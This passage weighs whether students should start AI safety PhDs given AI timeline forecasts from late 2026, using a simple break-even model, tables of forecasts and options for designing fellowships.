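Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, has made a similar argument about whole academic careers. In his August 2025 talk, *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2025), he told young scientists that people in San Francisco's AI world expected AGI in a few years and considered a decade a "really long" timeline. He gave a version of the talk at Stanford in June 2026, which the Chinese business site Huxiu covered in *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). If AGI came within three years, he said, the usual path from PhD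 to postdoc to tenure could lose much of its value, and a single prompt might soon beat a result that had taken two years. He objected to assuming that the academic path was safe, but he still recommended interpretability and safety as research topics.

### Why some researchers still recommend one

Adam Gleave, the 2022 Open Philanthropy fellow who co-founded FAR.AI, argued that AI safety lacks research leads, people who can develop their own agendas and supervise others. Learning to judge ideas takes practice, and testing one idea can take six months. A student who proposes ideas to an experienced advisor every week gets feedback much sooner. Engineers at companies usually learn faster than PhD students how to run experiments, but they mostly work on someone else's ideas, while independent researchers often have no mentor.

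In 2024 or earlier, Gleave wrote that becoming a research lead usually took about five years. He thought this looked unattractive if transformative AI was likely within five years, but much more promising if it was likely to take ten. Several of the forecasts published in November 2026 fall within five years, so by his reasoning the argument for starting a PhD now is weaker.

Late that year, Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher who had applied the year before, made a more cautious case in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (Chughtai, 2024). He argued that applying takes little time and money compared with what it offers. An application takes a few days to a few weeks, and fees are around $80 per programme. Applicants can wait until the following September to decide whether to start, and can leave later if something better comes up. A PhD also gives about as much research freedom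 as a series of short independent grants, with much more security.

Two of Chughtai's premises have changed. Short grants are an even less secure alternative since the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. But students applying now can't count on portable funding either, because neither large safety fellowship is taking applications. The argument about waiting still holds, and is more useful now that forecasts are less stable.

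Lawsen argued in a March 2023 post that a student's fit with a particular PhD matters more than timelines. A supportive supervisor, a good research group and a career that requires the degree can each make a large difference. Lawsen also argued that a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to a delay before real work begins, even with the courses at the start of an American programme. One of Lawsen's examples was Collin Burns, who in the second year of a PhD co-wrote the paper on finding truth inside language models.

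In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026), Phillip Isola, who runs a lab at MIT, responded to students who worried, after another three years of rapid progress, that a five-year plan would stop making sense. He wrote that they can change direction as the field moves, because their job is to find the edge of knowledge. He also thought that researchers have more influence when they work in public than in secret. *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (Chu, 2026) predicted that governments and companies will value trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it.

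Both sides have some interest in the outcome. Isola's lab depends on PhD students, and Sohl-Dickstein works for a company that competes with universities for the same people. Isola's advice is about AI research in general, so it doesn't establish that a PhD is the best way to reduce AI risks.

### Should a student plan for the median date?

The most useful disagreement in the comments on Lawsen's post was about how to read a forecast. Lawsen used a median date of July 2027 for AGI from Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions. This meant a 50% chance of AGI by that date, but the forecasters gave only a 7% chance that it would arrive in 2027 itself, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, then six years away.

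They also thought there was a 9% chance that AGI, as the question defined it, already existed. Excluding that possibility, the chance of still having time to work after six years was 41 ÷ 91, or 45%. If a PhD student achieved nothing for six years, and work after AGI was worthless, the degree would have to make later work a little more than twice as valuable to be worthwhile. Lawsen thought both assumptions were too harsh, so the required increase would be smaller.

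One commenter replied that this didn't support the title, because fewer people should do PhDs as timelines shorten, even if some still should. Lawsen doubted that anyone could usefully plan how many people in the field should take each path. Another commenter argued that the calculation understated the urgency, because the field was growing and each additional researcher would matter less later. They estimated that a year of work now could be worth three to ten times as much as a year of work a decade later. Growth of 10% a year would multiply the field by 2.6 over ten years, and 20% would multiply it by 6.2, so the top of that range requires growth of about 26%. Extra people also can't always make up for lost time in research, since 100 people working for one year usually achieve less than ten people working for ten years.

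Lawsen answered that people who work closer to the arrival of AGI will know more about what AGI looks like, and that experienced researchers may become more valuable as the field grows and brings in junior researchers who need direction. A PhD also replaces someone's least experienced years of work rather than pushing their whole career back.

Lawsen's title is too strong if timelines are as short as some people now expect. If the chance of having time left after the PhD were 10% instead of 45%, later work would have to be ten times as valuable by the same calculation. But the two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because the commenter who stressed urgency agreed that moving the median timeline from 25 years to 20 would hardly affect the decision.

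### A simple break-even model

The model below is an illustration, and its inputs are guesses. It compares a five-year PhD with starting direct safety work immediately. Direct work produces one unit of value a year until powerful AI arrives, and nothing afterwards. The chance of arrival is the same every year. The model uses three numbers:

- S is the chance that powerful AI has not arrived after five years.
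- r is the value of a year of the PhD, compared with a year of direct work.
- k is the value of a year of work after the PhD, on the same scale.

With a constant yearly chance of arrival, S is also the share of all expected working time that comes after the first five years. The PhD therefore wins if

r(1 − S) + kS > 1.

This is equivalent to k > r + (1 − r) ÷ S. If the median arrival is five years away, S is 0.5. For a student whose PhD years are worth half as much as direct work (r = 0.5), k must then exceed 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5.

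| Median arrival | S | k needed if r = 0.2 | k needed if r = 0.5 | k needed if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 25.8 | 16.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 years | 31% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 50% | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 71% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 14 years | 78% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Timelines hardly matter in the bottom two rows, where a modest improvement in later work is enough to justify the PhD. In the top row, almost no training could improve later work enough, so timelines largely determine the result. In the rows between, the result depends heavily on r, so a student who can do useful safety research from the start has much less to lose than one who spends years on an unrelated project.

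The table assumes that someone in a job would not improve. If five years of direct work made them 50% more productive, every value of k in the table would rise by 0.5.

But r can also be greater than 1. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* acknowledges that a safety organisation would probably fill a vacancy with another safety researcher, while a PhD place might otherwise go to someone uninterested in safety. If the next-best candidate would do the job 80% as well, taking it adds 0.2 units a year. A PhD student who does half as much safety research as the employee, and takes a place that would have gone to someone outside the field, adds 0.5 units, or two and a half times as much. For that student, the PhD is the better choice on any timeline, as long as it doesn't make later work less valuable.

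### Forecasts in late 2026

In November 2026, Patel announced that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change, because AI research, like mathematics, has many problems where a researcher can quickly check whether an idea works.

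Three days earlier, the forecasting group AI Futures Project had published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and has joined OpenAI's board, gave a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government would arrive within a year (Patel, 2026, *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*). His forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

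Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects powerful AI to take longer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI will improve itself explosively over the next three years. He doubts that better algorithms can keep producing such large gains without more computing power. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest and an AI Futures Project forecaster, gave a more than 50% chance of explosive self-improvement before 2029.

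An expert panel gave an even later date. Its median forecast in June 2026 was that AGI would exist by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

The last column below gives the k each forecast would require in the model if r is 0.5. The calculation converts each forecast into a constant yearly chance, which none of the forecasters proposed.

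| Forecast | Milestone | Rough median | k needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 1 year | 16.5 |
| Christiano: one in three within a year | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | 1.7 years | 4.3 |
| Patel: by 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field | 3 years | 2.1 |
| Erdil: median of 2040 | Full automation | 14 years | 1.1 |
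| Expert panel: median of 2050 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 24 years | 1.1 |

The forecasts in the table are for different milestones, some of which could come well before or after human safety research stops mattering. Even allowing for this, the forecasts vary so much that a five-year PhD looks hopeless under those at the top of the table and easy to justify under those at the bottom.

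Recent experience somewhat favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked predictions against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, had done worse. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to the panel's 2050 forecast, but 18 months is a short test for a forecast about the next few decades.

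Individual forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. A student who started a PhD in September 2025 has already seen these forecasts move by more than a year. They could move back just as fast, particularly if governments or companies slow AI development.

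### What the model leaves out

The model treats a PhD as a five-year commitment, but a student can leave after one year. With r at 0.5, a student who does so loses only half a year's worth of direct work. Lawsen noted that dropping out is easier than getting in, which favours starting. But the option to leave helps only if there is some warning before powerful AI arrives. Leaving can also upset an advisor and might make professors warier of other students interested in safety, as Chughtai acknowledged. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* recommends deciding in advance when to reconsider, because people find it emotionally hard to quit.

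Safety research takes time to reach the people who build AI, so work done close to the arrival of powerful AI may have less effect. If every result takes a year to have an effect, both paths lose the same amount of value and the comparison doesn't change. But if academic results take a year longer than a company's own research, r falls from 0.5 to about 0.4 with a three-year median, and the required k rises from 2.1 to 2.3.

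The growth of the field matters more. If the number of safety researchers grows by 15% a year and each person's contribution shrinks in proportion, then with a five-year median the required k rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Work can also become more valuable as powerful AI approaches, for the reasons Lawsen gave, and some of it may still matter afterwards.

The model's arrival date should be when a person's research stops making a difference, which for some topics could come before AI can do every job. The argument for training research leads assumes that good judgement about ideas will stay scarce. When Lifland and colleagues adjusted their model to fit the recent speed-up at Anthropic, its median estimate was that AI had the research judgement of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That estimate doesn't come from a direct test, but a PhD that starts in 2027 might teach a skill that AI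 has largely mastered by the time the student graduates.

AI could instead make some graduates more valuable. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics, even though it can now prove difficult results. If safety research depends on choosing the right question, a graduate with good judgement could direct many AI agents and achieve far more than before. Isola thinks society will want people who deeply understand each part of a system even if AI becomes smarter than they are. In the model, this would make k much higher for people with good judgement and lower for people whose main skill is running experiments.

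### The student's choice and the funder's

A student may have good reasons for a PhD that matter little to a safety funder. One is to enjoy the research, which Isola considers reason enough. Another is to prepare for a long career in case AI progress slows. A foreign student may also need a way to work in the United States, and a commenter on Chughtai's post described graduate study as one of the easiest ways. Students also have to consider their health, since PhD students tend to be unhappy.

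Most of Open Philanthropy's fellows had already started their PhDs, so a funder often isn't deciding whether someone does one. Refusing to fund a student who has already started doesn't send them into direct work.

For this group, the funder should ask how much extra safety research the award would produce before powerful AI arrives. Suppose a student who would otherwise spend five years on an unrelated project switches to safety on the first day. If the chance of arrival is the same each year, as the model assumes, the student would do an average of 3.6 years of safety research before arrival if the median is five years away, 3.0 years if it is three, and 1.4 years if it is one. That is still useful, especially if the student can produce results early.

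The full fellowship at MIT costs its funder about $117,000 a year. If the median time until powerful AI arrives is three years, a funder that pays each year and stops when AI arrives still spends $117,000 per year of useful research. A funder that has to pay for all five years at the start spends about $198,000 per year of useful research.

A generous award does more harm if it attracts someone who would otherwise have taken a good safety job, because the field loses the work they would have done there. The funder could ask finalists what they would do without the award, as the Future of Life Institute already asks current students, and treat a job offer from a safety organisation as a reason for caution.

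Unlike a student, who has only one career, a funder can also support work suited to several different timelines. One commenter on Lawsen's post suggested that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, the field might put 70% of its effort into the short ones and 15% into each of the others, because people can have more impact when time is short. A funder that followed this split could still pay for some PhDs.

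Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether short timelines deserve such priority. It describes a future in which AI research is fully automated soon and the safety community is rich from investments in AI companies but doesn't have time to spend most of the money well. In that future, saving money on PhDs would achieve little unless the funder could quickly find something better to fund.

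### Award designs that respond to timelines

A funder that is unsure when powerful AI will arrive could change the length and conditions of its awards rather than stop funding PhDs. None of the large safety programmes appears to have linked its awards to AI timelines, and the Future of Life Institute did not give timelines as a reason for its 2026 pause. The table compares five possible designs.

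| Design | If powerful AI looks closer than expected | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year commitment | The student can continue without finding new money | The funder can't move the money to faster work |
| Yearly renewal | The funder can stop within a year | The student can't promise an advisor that the money will last |
| Award for the final year | Most of the work is already done | It trains few new people |
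| Leave for outside work | The student can join an urgent project, then return | The thesis takes longer, and the student may not come back |
| Short grant | It ends within months | It rarely lets a student change advisor or topic |

A five-year commitment gives the student the most independence from a professor's grant. Yearly renewal weakens that independence if the student has to worry every spring about losing funding. A funder could reduce this worry by confirming each year's money a year in advance. It would then never have promised more than two years at once, or about $234,000 at MIT instead of $586,000 for all five. It would also make sense to base renewal on the student's work and plans, not the latest forecast, because otherwise a student could lose their income over a prediction that forecasters reverse a few months later.

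Students near the end of a PhD are a safer choice when timelines are short. Suppose a student has one year left, and that year is worth half as much as a year of direct work. If the median time until powerful AI is three years, finishing is worthwhile if it makes later work 13% more valuable, while a new student would need about 109%. Even with a one-year median, the student near completion needs only 50%. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Chad DeChant this kind of late-stage support. A funder still has to check that finishing matters, because many safety employers don't require the degree and the student might do better to leave.

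Letting fellows take leave would address the complaint that academics don't know which problems matter at leading companies. A fellow could spend six months with a company's safety team or a government institute, use models their university can't provide, and return with a better thesis topic. The funder could pause the stipend while an employer pays, so the leave would cost it very little. Buterin fellows would first need to ask whether the employment pledge covers such a job. The university would also have to agree, and international students would need to check whether their visas allow it.

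A student with a supportive advisor can use a short grant of a few thousand dollars to pay for computing and finish an experiment while the result still matters.
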